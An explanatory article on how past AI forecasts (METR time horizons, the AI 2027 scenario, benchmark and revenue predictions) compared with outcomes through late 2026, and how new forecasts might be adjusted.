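Forecasts can define the same term differently. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that matches the best person in the field, works faster, and costs little enough that a company can run it in large numbers. Under the newer definition, the milestone is reached when a company would choose its AI researchers over the best human ones. A company might prefer a million tireless AI researchers even if each were slightly worse than its best scientist, so the newer milestone could be reached first.

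Forecasts differ in their assumptions as well as their definitions. METR's 99% milestone is, if anything, easier to reach than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because people could still be essential for the last 1% of tasks, yet its median date is five years later. This gap reflects different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers now and how quickly that help will grow, both of which AI companies could measure.

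## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Since early 2025, most forecasts have underestimated how quickly models' test scores and AI companies' revenue would rise. Forecasts about work, politics and public opinion have more often overestimated how quickly AI would change them.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

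### Time horizons

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at that point, about five hours. Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised the result slightly in case the faster recent trend continued.

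Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours. In November, frontier models could reportedly finish week-long tasks, which suggests a time horizon of about 40 hours. That rough figure is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, first overestimated and then underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. Early in 2025 he thought an eight-hour horizon by August was plausible, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Growth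 then sped up. At the recent rate, the horizon would reach two working weeks around March 2027, about ten months earlier than he expected.

A larger group made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, who also sits on the panel, had forecast six hours.

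The table converts each forecast into the doubling time it implies.

| Forecast | Made | Median | Range | Implied doubling time | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 50% horizon | August 2025 | 80 hours around the start of 2028 | — | 5.6 months | About 40 hours in November 2026 |
| Cotra, 50% horizon at end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | 15–40 hours | 5.8 months | About 40 hours in November |
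| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | — | Under 3.5 months | About 40 hours in November |
| Panel's experts, 80% horizon at end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | — | 7.1 months | 3.1 hours by May |
| Todd, 80% horizon at end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 6 hours | About 5–9 hours | 4.2 months | On track in October |

An increase from Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later is three doublings, or one every four months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had already found that rate for recent models. Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast in January corresponds to a doubling every 4.4 months, so she gave less than a one-in-five chance that growth would continue at the four-month rate. The panel's experts in effect forecast a return to the old seven-month trend.

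### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

METR takes weeks to evaluate a model, so in February 2026 one forecaster tried to predict the 50% horizons of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from their scores on other tests. The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's method for the ECI, then fitted a line relating the resulting capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons for eight models from 2025. The line matched the latest of those eight well.

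The method's estimate for Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the 7.9 hours they expected, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding this model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another test, SWE-Bench Pro, look harder. Gemini took the lead with a predicted 11 hours, and Codex moved ahead of Opus even though there was no new information about either. Their ranking was fragile because the forecaster had only three or four scores for each, and the two had only one test in common.

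METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was higher than the forecaster's guess, but too uncertain to prove the guess wrong. The noise-corrected estimate of 7 hours and 38 minutes is very close to what the Twitter followers had expected. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work depends on a similar conversion from ECI scores to hours, so it may be just as sensitive to the choice of models and tests.

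### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario, with dates and numbers, in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

Readers began checking the AI 2027 scenario against events within months. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform*, one AI 2027 author apologized for the scenario's time-horizon graph and accepted that readers could reasonably judge the team on it. The same author argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the fast trajectory in the underlying model.

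AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress through 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so eight months of predicted progress took about a year. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

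AI time horizons grew more slowly than the published forecast showed, but its graph contained an error. The 80% time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, grew at 0.66 times the pace in the published graph and 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory from the same model. The 0.66 figure is the fairer score for what readers were shown, but 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

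Progress then picked up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. The readers who found models behind schedule in 2025 were right, but that delay was a poor predictor of progress in 2026.

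AI's time horizons are still far shorter than the scenario predicts. The scenario's corrected trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the real 50% horizon is 40 hours and is still 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, then the real 80% horizon is about seven hours, roughly a sixteenth of that. This gap is a good reason not to treat the scenario as confirmed, since the claim that AI's contribution is running five months early relies on METR's uncertain assessment of Anthropic.

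### Benchmarks and mathematics

In forecasts he began making in August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in June, which probably accounts for part of the increase, but models had already passed 32% on the original version a year earlier than Todd forecast. He also expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year before then.

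Part of Todd's explanation is that he misread how test scores grow. FrontierMath scores went from about 2% in late 2024 to 40% a year later. Adding another 38 points for 2026 would give a forecast of 78%, while repeating the gain in log-odds, as on the S-curve behind the ECI, would give 96%.

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the caliber of a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and on problems that need a new idea.

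Forecasts in an earlier survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people, most with some experience in AI, made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 81% |
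| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This may have made the group as a whole more accurate, but respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was four months old. Epoch AI calculates that with a current figure and threefold growth, the forecast would still have been only about $19 billion.

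### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small collection of prominent predictions, had settled five by September. Four had failed, all because they were too fast:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
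- Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025

The fifth, a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The ledger is a selection of predictions judged the loudest, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 made from 2018 to 2025.

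Altman's forecast seems to have been wrong only about timing. By 2026, most of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once, which fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months. Hinton's error was different, because radiologists do much more than read scans and hospitals change slowly.

*AI 2027* also predicted too much change outside the AI companies. Its authors say their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, though they wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing chip acquisition by mid-2026, but they have seen no sign of that. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and finds one clear miss, the essay's expectation that open-source models would fade.

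Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that none has appeared.

### Should new forecasts be adjusted?

The forecasts that underestimated capability progress did so for much the same reason. In 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Greenblatt's 170 days also fell between the 135 days he measured for 2025 and the historical 210. This was a reasonable hedge, since the speed-up could have been a single jump from reasoning models. But it makes the misses closer to one shared error than to many independent ones, so they are weak evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress next time.

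Adjusting for recent errors has also backfired. During 2025, Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* team pushed their dates back because progress had fallen short of their boldest expectations, but progress then accelerated. Kokotajlo brought his median date for an Automated Coder forward in April 2026 and again in August, to November 2027. Redwood Research has since put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, higher than the 25% Greenblatt gave before he lowered his estimate.

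In August, Cotra scored ten of her other forecasts for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She had given each of five easier tasks an 80% chance and each of five harder ones a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December.

By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple story game. Of the harder tasks, Cotra thought AI had produced publishable mathematics "in spirit", although it still explained its results poorly. She found no clear case of an agent organizing a child's birthday party, and AI was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

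That count is close to what Cotra's probabilities implied, with four and a half months left. She estimates that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, but she doesn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes, such as AI replacing all of a company's researchers. She chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

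A better correction is for forecasters to start from the recent trend on tests with checkable answers, and give a range wide enough to include the older trend. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every seven months gives roughly 150 hours at the end of 2027, and doubling every four months gives about 400. Allowing for a twofold measurement error widens the range to between 75 and 800 hours. The record gives no similar reason to bring forward forecasts about weddings, hospitals or the economy.
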